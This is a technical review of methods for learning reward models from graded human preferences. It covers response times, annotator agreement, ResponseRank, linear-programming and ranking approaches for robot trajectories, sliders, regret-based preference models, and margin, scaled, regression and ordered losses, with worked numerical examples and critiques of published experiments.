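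Another approach is to ask only about near-ties, where choices are less predictable and so more informative. But the algorithm doesn't know in advance which pairs these are, and people take longest to answer them. Li and colleagues compared the approaches using three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant, then ran the algorithm on simulated participants based on those fits. Adding times led to fewer wrong recommendations in all three datasets, even without subtracting non-decision time, and asking about near-ties did worst. The simulated participants followed the diffusion model, so the results don't show how much it would matter if real people departed from it. Li and colleagues also warn that times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention wanders.

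### Learning from one answer per pair

Averaging the times for each pair requires repeated answers, which preference datasets rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a model to predict the mean time $\hat t$ for each pair from its features. With $a=1$, the mean choice equals the reward difference times the mean time, so one could learn the reward difference $d$ by minimising $(C - d\,\hat t)^2$. But any error in the predicted time then goes straight into the reward. They therefore add a correction that uses a rough reward estimate $\tilde d$, for example from ordinary Bradley–Terry training:

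$$\big(C - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde d - d\,\hat t\big)^2.$$

Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482, but the model predicts a time of 0.55. Without the correction, the estimated difference is $0.964/0.55 = 1.75$. With a rough estimate of 1.8, it becomes

$$\frac{0.964 + 0.068\times 1.8}{0.55} = 1.98.$$

The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in $\hat t$ and $\tilde d$, so it is small if both are small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

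Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the errors of both this method and choice-only learning shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. As the true rewards get larger, the error grows only polynomially with response times but exponentially with choices alone, because nearly certain choices contain almost no information. If the preliminary estimates improve fast enough, the method eventually does as well as one that knows the true mean response time for every pair. For more flexible models such as neural networks, errors in the preliminary estimates have only a second-order effect on the error bounds.

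Their experiments used linear rewards, small neural networks and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. For the images, an existing scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the diffusion model generated every choice and response time. The corrected loss gave the most accurate rewards in all three settings. In a separate test with neural networks and an unknown boundary, it reduced regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, by 15% to 18% at the lowest and highest boundaries tested, compared with using choices alone. The uncorrected loss did almost as well on regret, so the correction mainly made the estimated sizes of the rewards more accurate. All of these response times came from the model that the loss assumes, so the experiments test the statistical method but not whether people's response times follow that model.

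*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also uses the ratio of mean choice to mean time, and extends the approach to generalisations of the diffusion model and to other models of decision-making.

### When anonymous annotators disagree

The method of Sawarni and colleagues assumes that everyone shares the same reward function. Suppose instead that half of the annotators value the first response 3 more than the second, while the other half value it 1 less. The average difference is 1 in favour of the first. With a boundary of 1, the first response wins 56% of the time, which gives an estimated difference of only 0.12. Dividing mean choice by mean time gives 0.21, which isn't much better.

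Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time and average the results. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 9 for a decision that takes 0.1, about 1 for one that takes 0.5, and 0.16 for one that takes 1. They prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of the average preference, whatever the mixture of tastes, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data without response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that binary labels alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a new type of person from examples in the prompt, but that adding response times solves the problem.

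The guarantee requires all annotators to have the same boundary. A developer who doesn't know the boundary can estimate it from the same data, mainly from the fastest responses, because preferences have little time to influence these. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a dataset of real choices between payments at different times. It performed as well as a version given the boundary, while the error of the choice-only method stopped falling as data increased. But the method gives fast responses large weights, which is a danger with paid annotators because someone who clicks without reading would appear to have strong preferences.

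### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank*, a method that Timo Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2025, makes a much weaker assumption. It doesn't use a formula to convert seconds into reward. It only assumes that, within a suitable group of comparisons, a higher signal usually means a stronger preference. The signal can be speed, a strength label or agreement between annotators. It works as follows:

1. **Group the comparisons.** For response times, put each annotator's comparisons in a separate group, so that nobody's 5 seconds counts against a slower colleague's 10. A developer can divide the groups further, for example by text length. If she trusts a signal across annotators, she can skip this step.
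2. **Rank the comparisons in each group by the signal.** The fastest choice goes first if the signal is time. Large groups and groups with ties have to be split into smaller rankings, each of which must fit into one training batch.
3. **Add an anchor.** This is an imaginary comparison with a fixed score of 0, which goes at the bottom of every ranking.
4. **Fit the reward model.** The score of a comparison is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

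The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the top item from the whole list, then the next from those that remain, and so on. If the comparisons have scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ from strongest to weakest, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{s_k}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor's term, $e^0$. It pushes every score above zero, so the model also learns which response won. For a group with only one comparison, the formula becomes $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+1)=\sigma(s_1)$, the Bradley–Terry probability. A developer can therefore include comparisons without a strength signal by giving each one its own group.

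Suppose a reward model gives two comparisons scores of 2 and 1. If the signal also ranks the comparison with the score of 2 first, the ranking has probability $0.67\times 0.73=0.49$ and the loss is 0.72. If it ranks them the other way round, the probability is 0.22 and the loss is 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases because the model picks both winners correctly. ResponseRank thus learns from ordered differences, which determine a reward up to its scale and origin if there are enough options.

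### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

Accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, only checks whether the better response gets the higher reward. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson distance correlation. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true distance between their utilities with the distance that the model predicts:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

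Suppose three items have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a model predicts 0, 2 and 3. The model orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But the true distances between the items are 1, 2 and 3, while the predicted distances are 2, 1 and 3, so the correlation over the three pairs is only 0.5.

Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it avoids the units problem in Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of squared errors. However, the correlation doesn't depend on the direction of preferences, so predictions of 0, −1 and −3 would score a perfect 1 even with every pair in the wrong order. It therefore only makes sense alongside accuracy. It also requires true utilities, which researchers have only in simulations, though Kaufmann and colleagues suggest an approximation for real data.

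### Simulated signals and the shuffled control

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated datasets with 50 training comparisons each. They created items with 20 attributes, used a random neural network as the true utility, and gave five groups of comparisons different response speeds. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match the accuracy or distance correlation that Bradley–Terry reached with all 50.

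A new training method can improve results for reasons unrelated to its extra data. To check this, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times among the comparisons while leaving the choices unchanged. If ResponseRank had still beaten Bradley–Terry, the times couldn't have been the reason. They also ran a version that ranked everyone's comparisons together. The average accuracies over 100 datasets were:

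| Simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | Times shuffled | Groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 69.9% |

The improvement disappeared when the response times were shuffled, so it came from the times. Kaufmann and colleagues consider the shuffled results a sign of robustness because accuracy stays well above chance (50%). But accuracy with shuffled times is about 9 points lower than when the times are ignored. They also describe the pooled version as slightly better than Bradley–Terry, but it is worse in all three rows. Grouping is therefore essential when people work at different speeds.

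The distance correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 without random noise, but only from 0.50 to 0.56 under the drift-diffusion model, which produced the noisiest times. A competing method that predicted times from an exact formula was slightly more accurate than ResponseRank (83.2% against 81.5%) when the formula was right and everyone worked at the same speed, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when speeds varied.

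Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards, using three simulated robots and a car merging onto a motorway. The strength signal was the exact difference in reward between two clips, which is better information than any person could give. In five runs without noise, ResponseRank had a higher average final reward on three of the four tasks, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all four. On the swimming robot, for example, the average rose from 21 to 168, but the margin of error on the 168 was 202.

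### Agreement and response times in MultiPref

The only test on human judgements of language used MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to predict one randomly chosen annotation for each pair. They then tried different signals of how strong each preference was and evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with prompts from outside MultiPref. Averaged over 30 runs, the scores were:

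| Strength signal | Score | Change from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | – |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | +0.6 |
| Random | 47.7% | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2% | −5.4 |

**Agreement.** The agreement score reflects both how many annotators agree and how strong they say their preferences are. It adds 1 for each clear preference and 0.5 for each slight one, subtracts opposing preferences, and divides the total by four. If two annotators clearly prefer a response, a third slightly prefers it and a fourth slightly prefers the other, the score is $(2+0.5-0.5)/4=0.5$. The 3-point gain therefore came from combining four people's graded judgements.

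When ResponseRank used annotator agreement to measure preference strength, it matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs but needed more annotations. The training set had about 7,850 pairs before ties were removed. Bradley–Terry used one annotation per pair, while ResponseRank used four, so 70% of the pairs required about 22,000 annotations, nearly three times as many. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test whether using the extra annotations to label new pairs would work better.

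They also tested Bradley–Terry with the same four annotations, replacing the single winner with a probability based on agreement. This raised its score by only 0.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, so the ranking method seems to use the information better. However, the ranking method is sensitive to errors. When they shuffled half of the agreement scores, it did worse than Bradley–Terry. Rankings of only two comparisons were less affected by noise but gained less from clean scores.

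**Stated strength.** The gain of 0.6 points from labels of "slight" or "clear" was well within the margin of error ($p=0.41$). Stated strength beat random rankings by 5.5 points, which suggests that the labels contain some information. But a third of the comparisons with stated strength had no partner with a different label, so they fell back on Bradley–Terry, while almost all the comparisons with random rankings were paired. Part of the 5.5-point difference may therefore reflect that stated strength used fewer rankings.

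On new pairs from MultiPref itself, even the control with random strengths raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%. Training Bradley–Terry for two passes through the data instead of three raised it to 74.2%, slightly above the 73.9% for stated strength. Most of the apparent benefit on MultiPref could therefore come from less overfitting, so the scores on RewardBench 2 are better evidence of whether strength information helps.

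**Response time.** Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times with annotator agreement, the best available substitute for true preference strength. Within each annotator's work, the correlation was only −0.08, whereas a useful signal would be strongly negative. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, so it mostly reflected how much there was to read. Grouping by length as well as by annotator weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05.

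This may be due to the data. MultiPref recorded the total time for a form on which annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their answers. Echenique and colleagues point out that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times. A proper test would time the choice separately from the rest of the form, and would also need a way to separate reading time from decision time.

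## Recovering rewards over sequences of actions

So far, most of the options have been single responses, each with its own reward. A robot's options are trajectories, which often share steps, so a judgement about one also limits the possible rewards of others. But with sequences, we also have to ask whether people judge a clip by the rewards the robot collects in it or by the quality of its decisions.

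### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

If an expert makes no mistakes, her demonstration shows that no other trajectory has a higher total reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every trajectory ties for best. Any other constant reward also fits if all trajectories have the same length.

Rescaling all the rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Adding the same number to every step's reward does too, unless the robot can affect how long the task lasts. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 per step until it finds the exit. If a developer adds 2 to every step, the robot gains 1 per step, so it earns the most by staying in the maze for ever. Comparing the total rewards of equally long clips wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both totals rise by the same amount (as long as neither clip runs past the exit).

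A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, and add $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves $\phi(\text{end})-\phi(\text{start})$. If every trajectory has the same start and $\phi$ is zero wherever the task ends, all the totals change equally and the best policy stays the same. (With discounting, the added term is $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.)

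### A two-step task

Suppose a delivery robot first chooses between the path and the lawn, then either leaves the parcel at the door or hands it over. Set the rewards for taking the path and leaving the parcel to 0. Let $x$ be the reward for crossing the lawn and $y$ the reward for handing over the parcel, both between −1 and 1. The four trajectories then have total rewards of 0, $x$, $y$ and $x+y$. Each further piece of information shrinks the set of possible rewards:

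| Information | New constraint | Share of possible $(x,y)$ left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| The expert takes the path and hands over the parcel | $x\le 0$ and $y\ge 0$ | 25% |
| Path and leaving the parcel is better than lawn and handing it over | $x+y\le 0$ | 12.5% |
| It is better by at least 0.5 | $x+y\le -0.5$ | 3.1% |

The demonstration shows that crossing the lawn is bad and handing over the parcel is good, but not which matters more. The developer needs to know this if the customer is about to leave and the robot can only catch her by crossing the lawn. Each trajectory in the comparison is better at a different step, so the preference between them shows which difference matters more, even though it is an ordinary comparison with no strength label.

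The comparison doesn't settle whether the robot should cross the lawn if doing so lets it hand over two parcels, for a total of $x+2y$. With $x=-0.6$ and $y=0.5$ it should cross, and with $x=-0.9$ and $y=0.1$ it shouldn't. The minimum gap settles this too, because it requires $x\le -y-0.5$. Since $x$ can't be below −1, $y$ can't exceed 0.5. So $x+2y$ is at most $y-0.5$, which is never positive, and the robot should stay on the path.

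The minimum gap also rules out $x=y=0$, which the other constraints allow. The size of the gap is meaningful only because the rewards have limits. Without limits, a developer could multiply $x=-0.6$ and $y=0.5$ by five, which would turn a gap of 0.1 into 0.5 without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Kim and colleagues' linear programme

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write constraints like these for tasks with many steps and random outcomes. They look for a set of rewards before choosing one, as with compatible utilities for single outcomes.

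Let $d_e(s,a)$ be the share of time the expert spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Her average reward is then $\sum d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. To check that no policy does much better, they introduce another unknown, $v(s)$, for each state:

$$v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s)\;-\;\sum_{s,a} d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\le\;\epsilon_g.$$

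The upper constraint makes $v(s)$ at least as large as the best total reward obtainable from $s$. The lower one requires the expert's expected total reward to be within $\epsilon_g$ of the average of $v(s)$, weighted by the probability $\mu_0(s)$ of starting in each state. Both constraints are linear in the unknowns $r$ and $v$. Kim and colleagues estimate the expert's behaviour and the transition probabilities $P$ from recorded trajectories, and add slack to allow for errors in these estimates.

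A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these constraints. To avoid it, they choose the allowed reward that most favours the expert over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. Comparisons can also shrink the set of allowed rewards. Each comparison requires the winner's total reward to be no more than $\epsilon_r$ below the loser's, where the slack $\epsilon_r$ allows for contradictory answers.

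This basic method uses only the order of the two trajectories. An extension accepts a strength $y$ between −1 and 1 and requires

$$R(\text{winner})-R(\text{loser})\;\ge\; c\,|y|-\epsilon_r,$$

where $R$ is a trajectory's total reward and the developer chooses the scale $c$. Strength thus sets a minimum gap but no maximum. If one preference has a strength of 0.8 and another 0.4, the solution may still give the weaker preference the larger gap.

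#### The guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that, under any reward in the set estimated from demonstrations, the expert is nearly as good as any policy that doesn't visit situations much more often than she does. The permitted shortfall includes one term that shrinks with more recorded trajectories and another that shrinks with longer ones. Zero reward also satisfies this guarantee, so it doesn't show that they have found the true reward. The guarantee is also too loose to be informative in their own experiments. With their settings, including 20-step trajectories, it permits a shortfall of more than 36, while no two policies can differ by more than 2. Reducing the length term to 0.1 would take trajectories of about 135 steps.

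Another theorem bounds how often the learned reward violates its constraint on a new comparison. The proof applies a standard inequality as if the reward had been fixed before the comparisons were collected, but the method chooses the reward to fit them. Suppose there are 20 unknown rewards and the answers are coin flips. Some set of values for those rewards will usually fit 15 such answers perfectly, but it will get about half of new ones wrong. The theorem's formula would put the error rate at no more than 28% with 90% confidence. A correct bound would have to depend on the number of unknown rewards.

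#### The tests

The experiments used small random tasks with ten states and two actions. The actions were worth 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the best policies under the learned and true rewards, averaged over 200 runs. The linear programme generally beat an existing method that learns from demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Adding comparisons helped, and graded comparisons helped more than binary ones.

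That last result isn't good evidence that preference strength helps. The simulated person made her binary choices using the Bradley–Terry model, and the trajectories had such similar rewards that she would pick the better one only about 54% of the time, whereas her graded answers always favoured the better one. The two versions also used different amounts of slack. A fair test would give both versions the same winners and vary only the strength information.

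The linear programme has a clearer advantage when a person makes no errors. Suppose she always prefers $a_3$ to $a_2$ and $a_2$ to $a_1$, but the dataset compares $a_1$ with $a_2$ over 40 times as often as $a_2$ with $a_3$. Kim and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit with bounded rewards can rank $a_2$ above $a_3$, because it uses the limited range of rewards to separate $a_2$ from $a_1$. The linear programme needs only one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ to get the order right.

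### Demonstrations as rankings

The linear programme lists every state and action, which is impossible for most robots. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that trains a neural network instead. LEOPARD turns all feedback into partial orderings, which rank some trajectories but may leave others unranked. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the robot has tried and bad demonstrations below. People can also rank the demonstrations against each other or compare clips of the robot's behaviour.

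For each trajectory $\tau_i$ with others below it, LEOPARD treats the ordering as a choice of $\tau_i$ from a set containing itself and those below:

$$P=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{\tau_k\prec\tau_i}e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}.$$

If a demonstration has a reward of 2, the robot's two attempts have rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$, this probability is 0.67. The attempts aren't ranked against each other, so they add nothing else to the likelihood. ResponseRank uses a similar formula to rank reward differences, but LEOPARD ranks the trajectories themselves and doesn't use preference strength. Raising $\beta$ for strong preferences wouldn't help, because a larger $\beta$ means that an answer is assumed to be more reliable, so a smaller reward gap is enough to explain it.

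Brown and colleagues prove that if the total ranking loss over all comparisons is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the learned reward puts every pair in the right order. Lower losses guarantee a minimum reward gap within each pair, for example 2.25 at a loss of 0.1 with $\beta=1$. But this minimum is the same for trivial and serious preferences, so it reflects how well the network fits the data, not preference strength. With 500 comparisons, the average loss would have to be below 0.0014 to meet the $\log 2$ condition, and a single pair of contradictory answers makes that impossible.

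They tested LEOPARD on two simulated walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a grid with a cliff, and a lunar lander. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the feedback. The average final rewards over up to 16 runs were:

| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD: comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD: good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
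| LEOPARD: comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD: good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD: all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Best rival: comparisons and good demonstrations | 1,540 | 1 | −684 | 150 |

LEOPARD clearly outperformed the other methods when all of them had comparisons and good demonstrations, though it also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use. The evidence for mixing types of feedback is weaker. Comparisons and good demonstrations together did better than good demonstrations alone on two tasks and worse on the other two. Brown and colleagues write that the full mixture did best on Cliff Walking, but the combination of good and bad demonstrations had the highest final score. The Cliff Walking averages also leave out runs with very low rewards, including three of the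 16 with good demonstrations alone and two of the 16 with comparisons added.

### Sliders

Robotics researchers had already asked people about strength. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two trajectories, $P$ and $Q$, and a slider that ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Their model of an error-free user puts the slider at

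$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

or at the nearer end if this is above 1 or below −1. Here $\delta$ is the largest reward gap between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it at which the user moves the slider all the way. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a gap of 2 puts the slider at 0.4, and any gap of 5 or more puts it at the end. The full model adds random error and rounds to the nearest notch.

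Wilde and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. An ordinary choice rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, while an error-free slider answer that isn't at either end gives an equation for the weights. With ten features, ten suitable answers would determine the weights up to scale, even if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ were unknown.

They chose questions in two ways. One picks the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most (information gain). The other picks two trajectories that are each best for some plausible user, but where giving one user the other's trajectory would be especially costly (maximum regret). In a driving simulation with 284 runs per method, they compared the slider with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". After 20 questions the results were:

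| Question selection | Similarity to the true weights: choice → slider | Share of the best possible reward: choice → slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 → 0.86 | 97% → 100% |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 → 0.76 | 97% → 100% |
| Random | 0.64 → 0.75 | 94% → 97% |

The slider helped with every selection method, but the robot was already driving almost as well as possible without it.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink. After ten questions, rewards learned from sliders predicted people's answers to new questions better than rewards learned from choices ($p<0.001$). The new questions in the main comparison also used sliders, which favoured the slider method. When people rated the trajectories the robot had learned, their ratings did not differ significantly between the formats. Participants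 found choices slightly easier and no less expressive.

People were also less precise than the simulated users. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider error to 0.1 in the simulations but, based on pilot trials, used 0.35 for people, about a third of the distance from the middle of the slider to one end. They suggest that their model of the errors may be wrong. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents the method again, along with a way to choose informative questions. In 2025, Brown and colleagues still listed slider feedback among the kinds of feedback that researchers had studied in isolation.

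### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All of these methods assume that people compare clips by their total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the reward a robot loses by not acting in the best way. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip is

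$$V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$.

The maze robot from earlier loses 1 per step and starts four steps from the exit. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 choice. The clip towards the exit has a regret of $-4-(-2-2)=0$, and the other has a regret of $-4-(-2-6)=4$. If the chance of preferring a clip is the logistic function of the difference in regret, people prefer the clip towards the exit 98% of the time.

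When outcomes are random, regret doesn't depend on luck. For example, a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision.

#### What regret can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They also give three cases where comparisons based on summed reward don't. If people never make errors, their choices reveal only the order of the totals, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. If trajectories can vary in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy without changing the comparisons. If each clip is only one step long, the comparisons don't show how much later rewards should count.

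But to judge by regret, an annotator has to know what the best behaviour is, and she is less likely to know this in the difficult tasks where developers most need help. Knox and colleagues did find that regret predicted people's choices better in a grid world and usually led to better policies, but they tested it on one simple task in which people could probably see the best route.

A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. The network then learns an approximation to the optimal advantage of each action, which is the negative of its regret. If the network learns this without error, training on it as a reward gives the same best policies as the true reward, because the best action in every state scores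 0 and all the others score less. In a deterministic task, the optimal advantage is the true reward after potential-based shaping, with $\phi=V^*$. Errors can be harmful, because if they make the learned scores around a loop add up to more than zero, the robot can collect reward by going round it forever.

#### What a strength label measures

A strength label has the same ambiguity. Someone who compares the two maze clips by summed reward should answer "no difference", while someone who compares them by regret should answer "much better". Asking for the answer on a slider or as a sum of money would not resolve this, because people could use either to report summed reward or regret.

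The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a locked door one step behind the maze robot leads straight outside. While the door is locked, stepping back has a regret of 2 and pushing the door has a regret of 1. Once the door is unlocked, the true reward totals −2 for going through it and −4 for the old route, so the robot should use the door. But if the developer has stored negative regrets as the rewards for each action, the door totals −3 and the old route 0, so the robot ignores the door, however precise the labels were.

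### Regret and language models

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), developers can derive the standard method for fine-tuning language models from either preference model, whether it uses total reward or regret. The two models are equivalent when both responses answer the same prompt and each ends the task. Both responses then start with the same maximum obtainable reward, no reward remains to be gained after they end, and adding words to a response has no random outcome. The difference in regret therefore equals the difference in total reward.

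In conversations with several turns, reward and regret can favour different replies. Suppose a user asks a vague question. A guess earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the conversation, while a clarifying question earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 1 on the next turn. The guess has the higher immediate reward, but its regret is 0.5, while the clarifying question's is 0. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its current reply, as if later turns didn't count. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but right if it is an advantage, which already takes later turns into account.

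*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also describes contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that uses regret to learn a policy directly from comparisons. This avoids recomputing $V^*$ each time the reward estimate changes. Developers could also influence which quantity people judge. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or question design affects which they judge. Instructions for labeling preference strength in conversations should therefore specify whether to judge only the current reply or also the state in which it leaves the conversation.

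## Training a reward model on graded preferences

Suppose an annotator marks one answer "much better" than another. A developer training a reward model on this pair can ignore the strength of the preference, or use it to change how far apart the two rewards should be or how much the pair counts. Developers have tried several ways of using it, with mixed results.

### Five loss functions

The grade $k$ runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and $\Delta = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's. A developer who discards the grade uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, for every pair.

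She can instead subtract a margin inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta-m(k)\big).$$

Higher grades get larger margins. In Lambert's example, a winner rated 5 and a loser rated 2 produce a margin of 3. The winner's reward must then exceed the loser's by 3 to bring the loss down to 0.69, the plain loss for a tie. The developer picks the margins, so she assumes she knows how large a reward gap each grade represents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes using one fixed margin for every pair as a common extension, but a fixed margin contains no information about preference strength.

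In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the grade:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-k\,\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

This has the same effect as including each "much better" pair in the dataset three times and each "slightly better" pair once. It assumes that a strong preference should count three times as much as a slight one, but assumes nothing about the size of the reward gap.

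Another option is regression, which treats the grade as a measurement of the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}}=\tfrac12(\Delta-k)^2.$$

Regression penalizes a reward gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount. It also makes the strongest assumption about the labels, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. This assumption is easier to defend for sums of money than for grades.

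The last option assumes only that the grades are in order. The annotator perceives the gap with some random error and then applies her cutoffs between grades, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the probabilities of the three grades are

$$\begin{aligned}P(3)&=\sigma(\Delta-c_2),\\ P(2)&=\sigma(\Delta-c_1)-\sigma(\Delta-c_2),\\ P(1)&=\sigma(\Delta)-\sigma(\Delta-c_1).\end{aligned}$$

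The probabilities of the grades that favor a response add up to $\sigma(\Delta)$, the Bradley–Terry probability that this response wins, where $\Delta$ is its reward minus the other response's. The loss is $-\log P(k)$, where $k$ is the grade the annotator chose. Training adjusts the cutoffs between grades along with the rewards, so the developer doesn't have to decide how far apart the grades are. Statisticians call this an ordered logistic model.

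For the top grade, this loss equals the margin loss with a margin of $c_2$. For lower grades the two losses differ, because the margin loss treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", while the ordered model also uses the fact that the annotator didn't choose a higher grade.

The ordered model still assumes that everyone has the same cutoffs. A developer could fit separate cutoffs for each annotator, but a dataset like HelpSteer3 has too few labels per person for this to work well. If each pair has only one label, a flexible network can keep improving the fit by scaling up the gaps and cutoffs together, so the developer has to limit their size or stop training early.

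ResponseRank's ranking loss is a further option, which uses only the order of the strengths within a group.

### One comparison under each loss

During training, these losses differ in how strongly they widen the gap. We can measure this pull by how fast the loss falls as the gap grows, which is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $1-\sigma(\Delta-m)$ with a margin, and $k(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ with scaling. In the table, a negative pull means that the loss narrows the gap, the margins equal the grades, and the ordered model uses cutoffs of 1 and 3.

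| Loss | "Much better", gap of 1 | "Much better", gap of 4 | "Slightly better", gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Regression | 2.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Ordered categories | 0.88 | 0.27 | −0.93 |

For a strong preference, the margin and scaled losses have almost the same gradient when the reward gap is 1. At a gap of 4, the margin loss has a gradient about five times as large as the scaled loss, because the gap exceeds the margin by only 1. The scaled loss has little effect there because the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap, so the gradient is close to zero even after it is tripled. A margin therefore specifies how far apart the rewards should be, whereas scaling gives a pair more weight only while the model ranks it wrongly or by a small gap.

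Neither loss makes the reward gap for a strong preference three times as wide as the gap for a slight one. If training stops when the gradient with respect to every gap has fallen to 0.05 in magnitude, the margin loss leaves gaps of 5.9 for "much better" and 3.9 for "slightly better", and the scaled loss leaves gaps of 4.1 and 2.9.

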